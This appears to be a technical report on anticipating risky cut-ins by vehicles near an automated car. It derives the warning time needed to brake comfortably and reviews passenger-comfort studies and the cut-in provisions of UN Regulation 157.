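# Anticipating risky lane changes by surrounding vehicles in automated driving

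## Risky lane changes, cut-ins and near-crashes

Lane-change prediction means forecasting whether a vehicle near an automated car is about to leave its lane. A human driver who moves over without enough room can cause a collision or force the automated car to brake hard. An early enough forecast would let the automated car slow down or leave room before the other vehicle enters its lane.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 33 m/s (about 119 km/h) in the left lane of a motorway with two lanes in each direction. Ahead of it, in the right lane, a car at 25 m/s is catching up with a lorry at 22 m/s, and the car's driver pulls out to pass. When that car reaches the marking between the lanes, its rear bumper is 16 metres in front of the automated car's front bumper.

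The automated car, whose safety is at issue, is the ego vehicle. The car that pulls out is the target vehicle, and its manoeuvre is a cut-in: a lane change that puts the target vehicle directly ahead of the ego vehicle. The crossing is the moment at which the target vehicle reaches the lane marking. At that moment the gap is 16 metres, and the closing speed, meaning how much faster the ego vehicle travels than the vehicle ahead of it, is 33 − 25 = 8 m/s. Dividing one by the other gives the time to collision (TTC):

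TTC = gap ÷ closing speed = 16 m ÷ 8 m/s = 2 s

If neither vehicle changes speed, they collide two seconds later. The same calculation applies to the target vehicle and the lorry. If the target vehicle was 15 metres behind the lorry and gaining on it at 3 m/s just before pulling out, it had five seconds to brake or leave the lane. An observer could have worked this out before the target vehicle moved sideways.

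A near-crash is an event in which the vehicles avoid colliding only because of a rapid evasive manoeuvre. In *Analysis of Lane-Change Crashes and Near-Crashes*, Fitch, Lee and colleagues (2009) define such a manoeuvre as braking, steering or accelerating that approaches the limits of the vehicle's capabilities. They analysed about a year of everyday driving by 241 people around Washington, DC, and found 135 lane-change events that met their criteria, of which 132 were near-crashes and three were crashes. Much of the research on this subject relies on near-crashes because crashes are so rare.

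A definition of danger has to include distance as well as time, because TTC can miss the risk of a small gap. Two cars travelling at the same speed have no closing speed and therefore no finite TTC, even if they are three metres apart. If the driver in front braked even lightly, the one behind would have almost no room to respond. Low closing speeds are typical of lane-change collisions. A 1995 analysis by Young and colleagues, cited by Fitch and colleagues, found that 78 per cent of them had closing speeds below 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

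### Two meanings of "risky"

*Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2025) describes a risky lane change as a sudden one, without adequate warning, that leaves other vehicles too little time to react. This description combines two properties that often, but not always, occur together: the change is abrupt or unsignalled, and it leaves others too little time or space.

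A smooth lane change after four seconds of signalling can still be dangerous if the driver merges eight metres ahead of an ego vehicle that is gaining on them. Such events are common in the Washington data. In 49 near-crashes, another vehicle entered an instrumented car's lane, and the intruding driver had signalled in 50 per cent of the moves to the left and 36 per cent of the moves to the right. The signal did not seem to help much, since Fitch and colleagues saw no clear difference in how quickly the instrumented drivers braked with or without it.

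An abrupt lane change can be harmless. If a fast car swings across without signalling 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and pulls away, the gap is large and growing, so the ego vehicle doesn't need to respond. Widening gaps are common. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) extracted 403,581 lane changes up to 75 metres ahead of instrumented cars in Michigan. The gap was closing in only 173,692 of them, or 43 per cent. A model that treated every abrupt lane change as a threat would raise the alarm over many vehicles that were already pulling away.

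A drift within the lane is not a lane change, and it is risky in neither sense as long as the vehicle stays on its own side of the marking. But its first half-second can look like the start of a lane change. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how to judge automated cars against human drivers, describes a "wandering zone" that allows for this. The zone is a band in the middle of the lane, as wide as the vehicle plus 0.375 metres on each side, and sideways movement within it counts as normal lane-keeping. Without such an allowance, a system can overreact. Mattas and colleagues (2022), cited by Olleja, ran several driver models on recordings of German motorway traffic and found that one often responded to the sideways wobble of vehicles that were not changing lanes.

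Lane changes forced by a slow vehicle ahead are the hardest to classify, because drivers usually make them less carefully but the effect on a car in the next lane still depends on the gap there. In 32 of the Washington near-crashes, the driver swerved to avoid something in front. Only 24 per cent of those swerving left had signalled, against 85 per cent of drivers making a planned change to the left. A third of the left-swerving drivers had not checked their left or centre mirror, or the left window, in the eight seconds beforehand. Fitch and colleagues counted these swerves as near-crashes because of the obstacle in front, so their figures do not show how often a swerve endangered someone alongside.

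For collision avoidance, a lane change is risky if it leaves nearby vehicles too little time or space to respond without an emergency manoeuvre, however the driver carries it out. This risk depends on the other vehicles as well as the one changing lanes. The cut-in in the opening example would be much less risky if the ego vehicle were also travelling at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle therefore needs to predict both whether the target vehicle will change lanes and what the gap and closing speed will be when it does. The way the driver changes lanes still matters because it largely determines how long the warning signs are visible.

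### Detecting a lane change and anticipating one

Detecting a lane change means recognising one that is already under way from the target vehicle's movement towards the lane marking. Anticipating one means forecasting it before that movement begins, from circumstances such as a lit turn signal, a slower vehicle ahead or a free space in the next lane. In reactive driving, the automated car responds only once the target vehicle has entered the automated car's lane.

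Detecting a lane change after it starts can give only limited warning. In near-crashes where another vehicle entered the instrumented car's lane, that vehicle took an average of 1.4 seconds from the start of its move to the crossing when moving left, and 1.3 seconds when moving right. The two vehicles were closest a little over two seconds after the move began. Swerves were quicker, at 1.2 seconds to the left and 0.9 to the right. A perfect detector that responded to the first sideways movement would therefore have given around a second of warning, perhaps a second and a half. These are averages over a few dozen events, mostly at 34 to 45 mph, and motorway figures may differ, but detection alone seems unlikely to give several seconds of warning.

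Turn signals can also help anticipate lane changes. In planned changes, drivers who signaled did so an average of 3.4 seconds before moving left and 3.9 seconds before moving right. For swerves, the averages were only 1.5 and 1.3 seconds, and many drivers did not signal at all. Anticipation otherwise has to rely on reading the traffic situation.

All of these times depend on when a lane change "starts", which researchers define differently. Olleja compares several current definitions. One uses the moment the vehicle crosses the marking, another the moment it leaves the wandering zone, and a third is based on whether the projected paths of both vehicles conflict. The thesis adds a definition under which the change starts when the vehicle moves sideways at 0.15 m/s or, failing that, when it comes within 5 centimetres of the marking while heading for it. This speed threshold is a compromise.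 In a tenth of ordinary driving without lane changes, vehicles moved sideways faster than 0.17 m/s, so the threshold is within the range of normal wobble and produced some false positives. Raising it to 0.20 m/s or more made it useless, because the distance rule then determined the start of every lane change.

The choice of crossing moment can change a reported warning time by more than the differences between competing models. Zhao and colleagues, for example, time a lane change from when the vehicle's centre line passes over the marking, which happens after its side reaches the marking. For a car 1.8 metres wide moving sideways at 0.9 m/s, the difference is one second. The table shows two alarms for an invented lane change in which the sideways movement begins 1.5 seconds before the crossing.

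| Moment from which the warning is counted back | Alarm 1 s before any sideways movement | Alarm 0.5 s after sideways movement begins |
|---|---|---|
| First sideways movement | 1.0 s | −0.5 s (too late) |
| Crossing (side of vehicle reaches the marking) | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Centre line passes over the marking | 3.5 s | 2.0 s |

The alarm in the right-hand column is pure detection, but the last counting method credits it with two seconds of "prediction". A system with a reported time of 2.0 seconds may therefore be worse than one with a reported time of 1.0. Anticipation time allows a fair comparison when it is defined as how long before the crossing a model gives a correct warning.

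### How common the problem is

Papers on lane changes often repeat that the United States has 240,000 to 610,000 police-reported lane-change crashes a year, with about 60,000 people injured. Zhao and colleagues still gave these figures in 2016, but a review by Fitch and colleagues had already traced them to publications from 1994 and 2001, so the crashes happened at least a quarter of a century ago. The review also gives a similarly old estimate of another 386,000 crashes that were not reported to the police.

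A newer official count, which measures something slightly different, comes from *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the yearly compilation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2023, 556,309 vehicles were merging or changing lanes before a single-vehicle or two-vehicle crash, or 5.7 per cent of all vehicles in such crashes. Of the vehicles merging or changing lanes, 838 were in fatal crashes, 80,291 in crashes that injured someone, and 475,180 in crashes with property damage only.

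This figure counts vehicles, so a crash in which both drivers were changing lanes is counted twice, and the number of crashes is between about 278,000 and 556,000. It leaves out pile-ups of three or more vehicles and includes crashes in which the lane change may not have been the cause. The result falls inside the old range, but the two cannot be compared to identify a trend because NHTSA replaced its system for sampling police reports in 2016. The online portal for its *Traffic Safety Facts* carries a warning that estimates from before and after the switch are not comparable.

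None of these totals isolates cut-ins. They also include sideswipes, in which the vehicles are alongside each other and braking by the one behind would not have helped. The totals are best treated as an upper limit, probably a generous one, on the police-reported crashes that early warning of cut-ins could prevent.

### Three sources of evidence

Most of the research on predicting risky lane changes draws on two collections of recorded traffic and one simulator.

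- **highD** is a set of drone recordings of everyday traffic on German motorways, made in 2017 and 2018. Its 60 recordings last about 17 minutes each and yield the paths of 110,000 vehicles.
- **SHRP2**, the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program, followed more than 3,000 US volunteers between 2010 and 2013 in cars fitted with cameras, radar and other sensors. It includes near-crashes as well as ordinary driving.
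- **CARLA** is a driving simulator in which researchers can stage a scene and read off the position, speed and signals of every vehicle. Manzour and colleagues used it to rebuild scenes from dashboard videos of real accidents and near-crashes, which became their CRASH dataset of risky lane changes.

highD, SHRP2 and CARLA each lack something that another provides. highD has exact paths for many vehicles but covers only about 17 hours of traffic, and emergencies are rare. Zhao and colleagues calculate from 2013 figures that an average US driver would take 38 years to have one police-reported crash. Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022) write in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* that most traffic datasets seldom capture driver mistakes and safety-critical situations. SHRP2 does contain them, but not many; one study in Olleja's thesis used 38 cut-in near-crashes from it.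 Researchers can create as many dangerous cut-ins as they want in CARLA, but the simulated drivers may not show the same warning signs as real drivers, or show them at the same moment.

### The argument for early warning

The case for giving an automated car early warning of risky lane changes rests on four premises.

1. The signs of a risky lane change appear early enough for the ego vehicle to use them.
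2. A model can read those signs without too many false alarms.
3. The ego vehicle's early response makes the outcome safer than reactive driving would.
4. Other drivers' reactions to that response do not cancel the gain.

All four premises are necessary to the argument. The first depends on human behaviour, and sudden swerves are the hardest case, because a driver who decides to change lanes one second beforehand cannot give three seconds' notice. How much notice is enough depends on how hard the car may brake. The second premise is harder to satisfy than a high test-set score might suggest, because drivers often wobble in their lanes and close on lorries without cutting anyone off. Even if both premises hold, a model does not help if the car responds badly to the warning or would have coped just as well without it.

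The fourth premise gets the least attention, perhaps because it can't be tested on recorded traffic, where the other vehicles follow the same paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Drivers on the road respond to it. If the ego vehicle slows early, the driver behind may be too close to stop, and the driver of the target vehicle, who might otherwise have waited, may move into the wider gap. Queiroz and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts in front of an automated car and nearly hits it. Several nearby vehicles are then likely to react too, and the automated car's response strongly influences what happens next.

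## How much warning a car needs to brake comfortably

A warning is early enough if the ego vehicle can still slow down without exceeding the braking limit its designers chose. The required warning time follows from simple mechanics and depends mainly on the closing speed, the gap and that limit.

### The needed warning time

An ego vehicle is closing at v metres per second on a target vehicle that is about to cut in. If the ego vehicle did nothing, the gap at the crossing would be g metres. When a warning comes T seconds before the crossing, the gap is g + vT metres, because the ego vehicle would close another vT metres in that time.

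The ego vehicle then uses up distance in two stages. Its sensors, software and brakes take d seconds to respond, and the gap shrinks by vd. After that it brakes at a constant a metres per second squared. The closing speed falls steadily from v to zero over v/a seconds, so it averages v/2, and the gap shrinks by another v²/(2a). If the ego vehicle is to keep a gap of m metres, then

g + vT − vd − v²/(2a) = m

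and solving for T gives the needed warning time:

T = d + v/(2a) − (g − m)/v

The middle term is half the time spent braking. The last term is the time the ego vehicle would take to close the spare distance, which is the part of the gap it can give up. This term reduces the warning needed because the vehicle can keep braking after the crossing. The warning needed does not depend on the ego vehicle's own speed, so a cut-in at 60 km/h needs the same warning as one at 120 km/h if the closing speed and gap are the same.

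The formula assumes that the target vehicle keeps a constant speed and that the ego vehicle reaches its full braking rate immediately and holds it. Either assumption can make the formula underestimate the warning needed.

Raiyn (2025), in *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics*, judges whether a cut-in is safe by comparing the TTC with a margin made up of a reaction time and a term that grows with the closing speed. This test resembles the formula with T and m set to zero, which checks whether the car could wait for the target vehicle to arrive before braking and still stop short of it.

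### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at 10 m/s on a car that crosses into its lane 15 metres ahead. If it must keep a gap of 5 metres, it has 10 metres to spare. Without any warning, it uses 5 of those metres during the half-second delay before the brakes act. Losing the 10 m/s of closing speed in the remaining 5 metres takes a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is about the limit on a dry road. Merely avoiding contact, with no gap left over, would take 5 m/s².

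With a braking limit of 2 m/s², the needed warning time is

T = 0.5 + 10/(2 × 2) − (15 − 5)/10 = 2.0 s

and with a limit of 3 m/s² it is about 1.2 seconds. The formula also works in the other direction, giving the braking rate that a certain amount of warning makes necessary. The table does this for the same gap, margin and delay at two closing speeds.

| Warning before the crossing | Braking needed at 10 m/s closing speed | Braking needed at 20 m/s closing speed |
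|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m/s² | No braking rate is enough |
| 1 s | 3.3 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 1.4 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| 5 s | 0.9 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

The first second of warning reduces the braking a car needs far more than the third does. At 10 m/s, it cuts the required braking rate by two thirds, from an emergency stop to firm but manageable braking. At 20 m/s, it makes braking in time possible, but only as an emergency stop. Based on the times Fitch and colleagues measured, a detector that responds to the first sideways movement gives roughly one second of warning.

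The car needs more warning at higher closing speeds because it has more speed to lose and covers the spare distance sooner. For braking at 2 m/s², the needed warning time rises to 5.0 seconds at a closing speed of 20 m/s and falls to −1.0 seconds at 4 m/s. The negative value means that the ego vehicle can receive its warning one second after the crossing and still keep its 5 metres, so reactive driving is enough. With this gap, advance warning is needed above a closing speed of about 5.4 m/s.

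The warning needed depends heavily on the gap. If the target vehicle leaves only 6 metres at a closing speed of 4 m/s, the ego vehicle has one metre to spare instead of ten and needs 1.25 seconds of warning. In the worked example, forecast errors shorten the warning by 0.1 seconds for every metre by which a system overestimates the gap, and by about 0.35 seconds for every metre per second by which it underestimates the closing speed.

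On slippery roads, the car may be unable to brake hard even if its passengers would tolerate it. *OSC2Runner* (2026), which describes a tool for running scripted driving scenarios in CARLA, reports a test with road friction reduced to 0.4, where the simulated car could brake at no more than about 3.5 m/s². In the worked example, a car with that limit would hit the target vehicle at a closing speed of about 5.5 m/s if it had no warning, but would keep the full 5 metres if it had 0.9 seconds of warning.

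### Building up the brakes gradually

No car reaches its full braking rate instantly, and passengers would not enjoy it if it did. Suppose the designers limit jerk to J metres per second cubed. The braking rate then takes a/J seconds to build up to a, and as long again to ease off at the end. The whole manoeuvre lasts v/a + a/J seconds. If the build-up and the release mirror each other, the closing speed still averages v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) + va/(2J). Dividing the second part by v gives the extra warning the car needs:

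extra warning = a/(2J)

With a braking limit a of 2 m/s² and a jerk limit J of 1 m/s³, limiting jerk adds one second to the warning time, so the worked example needs 3.0 seconds instead of 2.0. The added time is slightly shorter if the car releases its brakes abruptly. The expression does not apply at closing speeds below a²/J, because the car matches the other vehicle's speed before its braking reaches a.

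A strict jerk limit also removes much of the benefit of allowing harder braking. In the worked example, raising the braking limit from 2 to 3 m/s² reduces the warning needed by 0.8 seconds without a jerk limit, but by only 0.3 seconds with jerk limited to 1 m/s³, because the car takes so long to reach the higher braking rate. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes this gradual build-up in its stopping distances, with one build-up time for comfortable braking and a shorter one for braking at the physical limit.

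### If the target vehicle changes speed

A driver who cuts in may have to brake immediately afterwards, for instance because traffic in the new lane is slower than expected. Raiyn lists this among the critical cases. When both vehicles brake, the closing speed falls only at the ego vehicle's braking rate minus that of the vehicle ahead.

In the worked example with two seconds of warning, the ego vehicle has slowed by 3 m/s at the crossing. It is closing at 7 m/s with 17.25 metres left, on course to keep its 5-metre margin. If the target vehicle now brakes at a steady 1 m/s², the ego vehicle must immediately increase its braking from 2 to 3 m/s² to keep that margin. If it stays at 2 m/s², it will hit the target vehicle about 3.2 seconds after the crossing. It would have needed about 2.75 seconds of warning to keep the margin without braking harder than 2 m/s². If the target vehicle brakes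 at 2 m/s² or more, an ego vehicle limited to 2 m/s² cannot reduce the closing speed until the target vehicle eases off.

Speed varies somewhat even in ordinary lane changes. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Li and colleagues, 2020) simulates a driver who speeds up in the first half of a six-second lane change and slows down in the second, with a peak acceleration of 1.2 m/s². This driver is going about 2.3 m/s faster halfway through than at either end, so an ego vehicle that measured the closing speed at the halfway point would underestimate the final closing speed by that amount. A driver who speeds up and stays at the higher speed has the opposite effect and makes the cut-in easier to handle.

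### What passengers find comfortable

This report has so far used 2 m/s² as the rate for comfortable braking. Studies with passengers have found comfortable rates from well below that figure to slightly above it, partly because the researchers presented the braking in different ways.

De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) report the strictest results in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They put 23 people in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform and had them rate 136 short pushes, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s², with their eyes closed. For forward pushes, the typical participant's rating was no worse than "good" up to 0.89 m/s² and "so-so" up to 1.23 m/s², while anything above 2.12 m/s² was "terrible". Thresholds for backward pushes, the closest equivalent to braking, were 0.1 m/s² lower. On this scale, braking at 2 m/s² is "very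 bad".

That judgment is probably too harsh for a car slowing behind a cut-in. The participants couldn't see what was coming, and some said the unpredictability itself was unpleasant. The pushes were also brief and reversed direction partway through, whereas slowing by 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes five seconds of steady braking.

Passengers in a real automated car found gentle braking comfortable. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) drove 36 people around a test track in an automated VW Golf that slowed for curves, a speed limit and a stop sign. The car braked at up to 1.0 or 1.5 m/s², with an initial jerk of 0.6 or 1.0 m/s³. All three braking patterns scored above 6 on average on a seven-point comfort scale, and looking at a phone instead of the road made no significant difference. However, the track had no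 other traffic, and nothing happened suddenly.

Two of those patterns imitated a professional chauffeur, who lifted off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked. In the worked example, the more forceful version, which peaked at 1.5 m/s², would need about five seconds of warning, compared with 2.8 seconds for constant braking at 1.5 m/s². An automated car could therefore brake like the chauffeur only if it forecast lane changes very early.

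*Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) tested harder braking on 41 people in a real automated car. Passengers generally preferred braking at 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² to 3.5 m/s², but they accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. This is the best evidence that passengers would tolerate firm braking in a sudden cut-in, though the study covered pedestrian crossings and junctions, not motorways.

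The passengers who accepted braking at 3.5 m/s² could see the reason for it, so that figure may not apply when the ego vehicle brakes on a prediction. If it brakes before the target vehicle has moved sideways, its passengers may not have noticed any reason to brake and may tolerate less deceleration. Early braking would then have to be gentler.

In a large study of ordinary drivers by Feng and colleagues (2017), cited by de Winkel and colleagues, 99 per cent of acceleration events were at or below 2.85 m/s². De Winkel's team found a 99th percentile of 2.2 m/s² in their own recordings from The Hague. Braking at 2 m/s² is therefore noticeable and fairly unusual, but within the range of everyday driving. It is a reasonable limit for an occasional cut-in, while 1 to 1.5 m/s² suits a ride that passengers would call comfortable.

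Sideways motion is even less comfortable, which matters if a car might swerve instead of braking. In the Delft simulator, the thresholds for sideways pushes were 0.25 m/s² lower than those for forward ones. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study of 24 people, also found that sideways and rotational motion affected comfort more than speeding up and slowing down.

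### How much jerk is too much

Evidence on jerk is less settled. Horn and colleagues cite 0.53 m/s³ as the threshold at which people just notice jerk. They also cite earlier work in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adopts a comfort limit of 0.9 m/s³ from a previous study. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) uses limits of 1 m/s³ for comfortable jerk and 2 m/s³ for acceptable jerk, and classes higher values as unsafe.

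De Winkel and colleagues found instead that pushes with higher jerk were, on average, slightly less uncomfortable. But for a given peak acceleration, higher jerk also made the push shorter, and some participants said the briefest ones were over too quickly to bother them. Others disliked the stronger kick. The effect was small and went in opposite directions for different people, so the researchers do not rule out that high jerk makes braking less comfortable. A jerk limit of about 1 m/s³ fits most of these results, but it is cautious and adds one second to the warning needed for braking at 2 m/s².

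### Limits for adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, has had numerical braking limits for years. Nalic and colleagues give those in the international standard ISO 22179. Average automatic braking must not exceed 3.5 m/s² at speeds above 20 m/s, or 5 m/s² at speeds below 5 m/s. The corresponding jerk limits are 2.5 and 5 m/s³. ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), replaced ISO 22179 and kept its requirements with minor changes. A draft fourth edition of ISO 15622 is now before ISO's members for a vote.

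These figures are upper limits for a driver-assistance system, and braking at those limits will not feel comfortable. De Winkel and colleagues note that the older standard gives no empirical basis for its values. Peng and colleagues doubt that limits written for cars with a driver in control are suitable when everyone in the car is a passenger. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) warns that capping acceleration and braking may make a following system unstable or even cause collisions. Without warning, an ego vehicle held to 3.5 m/s² on a dry road would hit the target vehicle, like the one on the slippery road earlier. Legal thresholds for when an automated car must avoid a cut-in collision are based on harder braking than this.

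### ISO 2631-1 and its overlapping ranges

Another standard, ISO 2631-1, rates vibration by how people feel it. A filter strengthens or weakens each frequency of the acceleration measured at the passenger's seat, according to how sensitive people are to that frequency. The filter for horizontal motion is called W<sub>d</sub>. The rating is the root mean square (RMS) of the filtered signal, which is the square root of the average squared value over the chosen period. For horizontal motion, the squared forward and sideways values are added together before averaging.

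An annex to the standard links the result to approximate levels of discomfort. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists these levels as follows.

| Weighted RMS acceleration | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0.315 m/s² | Not uncomfortable |
| 0.315–0.63 m/s² | A little uncomfortable |
| 0.5–1.0 m/s² | Fairly uncomfortable |
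| 0.8–1.6 m/s² | Uncomfortable |
| 1.25–2.5 m/s² | Very uncomfortable |
| Above 2.0 m/s² | Extremely uncomfortable |

The ranges overlap because people and situations differ. For example, manoeuvres at 1.3 and 1.5 m/s² each count as both "uncomfortable" and "very uncomfortable", so the scale is too coarse to separate moderately different ways of braking. This problem arises when Manzour and colleagues apply the scale to simulated cut-ins.

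A bigger problem is that the method suits sustained vibration better than a single spell of braking. The filter weakens slow changes, and five seconds of steady braking is a very slow change. De Winkel and colleagues tested the standard's vibration model against their participants' ratings, and it explained only 24 per cent of the variation for the typical participant. Their own statistical model, based mostly on peak acceleration, explained 75 per cent. The standard's model also predicted more discomfort at higher frequencies, where participants reported less. De Winkel and colleagues concluded that the standard's model does not suit the short movements typical of car travel. Peak deceleration is the better guide for choosing a braking limit, provided it is the deceleration the car actually undergoes. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) likewise judges comfort on realised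 acceleration instead of what the software commanded.

### Choosing a prediction horizon

The table below combines the braking and jerk limits, again for a 15-metre gap, a 5-metre margin and a half-second delay.

| Braking and jerk limits | Closing at 4 m/s | Closing at 10 m/s | Closing at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² and 0.6 m/s³ (gentlest test-track braking) | 0.8 s | 5.3 s | 10.8 s |
| 1.5 m/s² and 1.0 m/s³ | 0.1 s | 3.6 s | 7.4 s |
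| 2.0 m/s² and 1.0 m/s³ | 0 s | 3.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 3.5 m/s² and 2.5 m/s³ (cruise-control ceiling) | −0.7 s | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |

No single prediction horizon suits all of these cases. Under the limits in the third row, ordinary cut-ins, with closing speeds up to about 10 m/s and gaps of around 15 metres, need up to three seconds of warning. The cut-in from the opening example, at 8 m/s and 16 metres, needs 2.1 seconds. Severe cut-ins need roughly four to six seconds. These include cut-ins at closing speeds of 15 to 20 m/s and slower ones where the target vehicle leaves no spare distance. For example, a cut-in at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 metres needs 4.0 seconds. With less warning, a car can still avoid many collisions, but it has to brake harder than its passengers would like.

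## When careful human drivers brake, and what regulation expects

The braking limits discussed so far concern comfort. Approval rules for automated cars are less demanding, specifying only which collisions the car must avoid, however hard it has to brake. United Nations rules set this requirement by comparing the car with a careful human driver, so it depends heavily on when such a driver would brake.

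### The duty to avoid preventable collisions

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods without driver input. It entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

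Above all, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. A separate clause requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, so that the car drives smoothly and reduces the risk before a situation becomes critical. Cutting-in vehicles are one of the clause's two examples. This clause comes closest to requiring early warning, but it gives no figure for how early the car must act.

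The regulation also allows the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre only if a collision risk is "imminent", meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. After a milder cut-in, the system must restore its following distance without harsh braking.

The human standard is a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja explains that average driving may be too low a standard for approving automated cars, so several proposals use an attentive, skilled or careful driver instead.

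### The cut-in clause

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 gives the duty a number. The system must avoid a collision with a cutting-in vehicle if

TTC > v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The TTC is the one that applies when the target vehicle's nearest front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The duty has two further conditions. The target vehicle must keep a constant speed, lower than the ego vehicle's, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches that point.

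The right-hand side is the braking calculation from the previous section with no advance warning and no safety margin. A car that responds after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² would just avoid contact. The table compares the gap at which the duty begins with the gap a car would need to brake at no more than 2 m/s², also without warning, with a half-second delay and a 5-metre margin.

| Closing speed | TTC above which the car must avoid a collision | Corresponding gap | Gap needed to brake at 2 m/s² |
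|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.68 s | 2.7 m | 11 m |
| 8 m/s | 1.02 s | 8.1 m | 25 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m | 35 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m | 115 m |

When the gap is between these two values, a car that gets no early warning can meet its legal duty only by braking harder than passengers like. Early warning would let it brake more gently, but the clause does not require that.

In the opening example, the target vehicle crosses the lane marking 16 metres ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s. If it moves sideways at 0.9 m/s, then a third of a second later its tyre is 0.3 metres past the marking, the gap is 13.3 metres and the TTC is 1.67 seconds. That is well above the 1.02-second threshold, so the ego vehicle must avoid the collision.

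The worked example from the previous section, with a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, falls just outside the clause. After the same third of a second, the gap is 11.7 metres, slightly under the 11.8 in the table. If the driver had moved sideways at 1.2 m/s, the gap would have been 12.5 metres and the clause would have applied. The duty can therefore cover a quicker cut-in but not a slower one with the same gap at the crossing, even though the quicker one gives less notice.

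The visibility condition is easy to meet. At a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s, the movement must begin about 0.4 seconds before the crossing, and even the quickest group of swerves in the Washington near-crashes averaged about twice that. A car that detects lane changes promptly and brakes hard can satisfy the clause without predicting them.

The clause does not cover a target vehicle that brakes after cutting in, because its speed is no longer constant. Another paragraph requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle had just cut in too close. The United Nations text states that a system may not be able to avoid every collision in such conditions, but that it must still not switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably.

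### Two models of a careful driver

An annex to the regulation contains two mathematical driver models as guidance on which collisions are preventable. Neither model can steer to avoid a collision. An assessor simulates a cut-in with one of the models driving the ego vehicle. If the model avoids the collision, a careful human could presumably have avoided it too, and the automated car should do at least as well. The models also cover a braking vehicle ahead and a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one.

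The first is the competent and careful driver model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe how it handles a cut-in:

1. Nothing happens while the target vehicle stays in its wandering zone. The model starts to respond when the vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
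3. After those 1.15 seconds, it brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds. Otherwise it waits until the TTC falls that far.
4. Deceleration builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

The regulation gives no sources for these values, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some background on them.

The delay is the same however fast the target vehicle moves sideways. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane. When it leaves the wandering zone, its side is 0.475 metres from the marking. If it drifts at 0.4 m/s, it reaches the marking just as the model starts braking. At 0.9 m/s, the model starts braking 0.6 seconds after the car reaches the marking, and at 1.5 m/s, 0.8 seconds after.

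At a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s, the model avoids a collision in the opening example. It starts braking when the gap is 11 metres and matches the target vehicle's speed with a gap of about 4.5 metres remaining. In the worked example, it hits the target vehicle at about 3 m/s, so an assessor using this model would class the collision as unpreventable.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model. It projects the paths of both vehicles and checks, sideways and lengthways, whether the target vehicle could end up in the ego vehicle's way. If so, it calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the ego vehicle is no longer driving defensively, and the critical score rises when a collision is imminent. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous instead of either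 safe or unsafe.

While the critical score is zero, braking increases in proportion to the proactive score, up to 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces braking at 2 m/s². Once the critical score rises above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s². This is less than the first model's 7.6 m/s², but the model compensates by starting to brake earlier.

The Fuzzy Safety Model counts braking at 4 m/s² as comfortable, but passengers in the studies above preferred gentler braking. The braking also starts abruptly, with a jerk of 12.65 m/s³ in both models, compared with a comfort limit of about 1 m/s³. The Fuzzy Safety Model is therefore a better guide to when a car might start braking than to how hard or abruptly it should brake.

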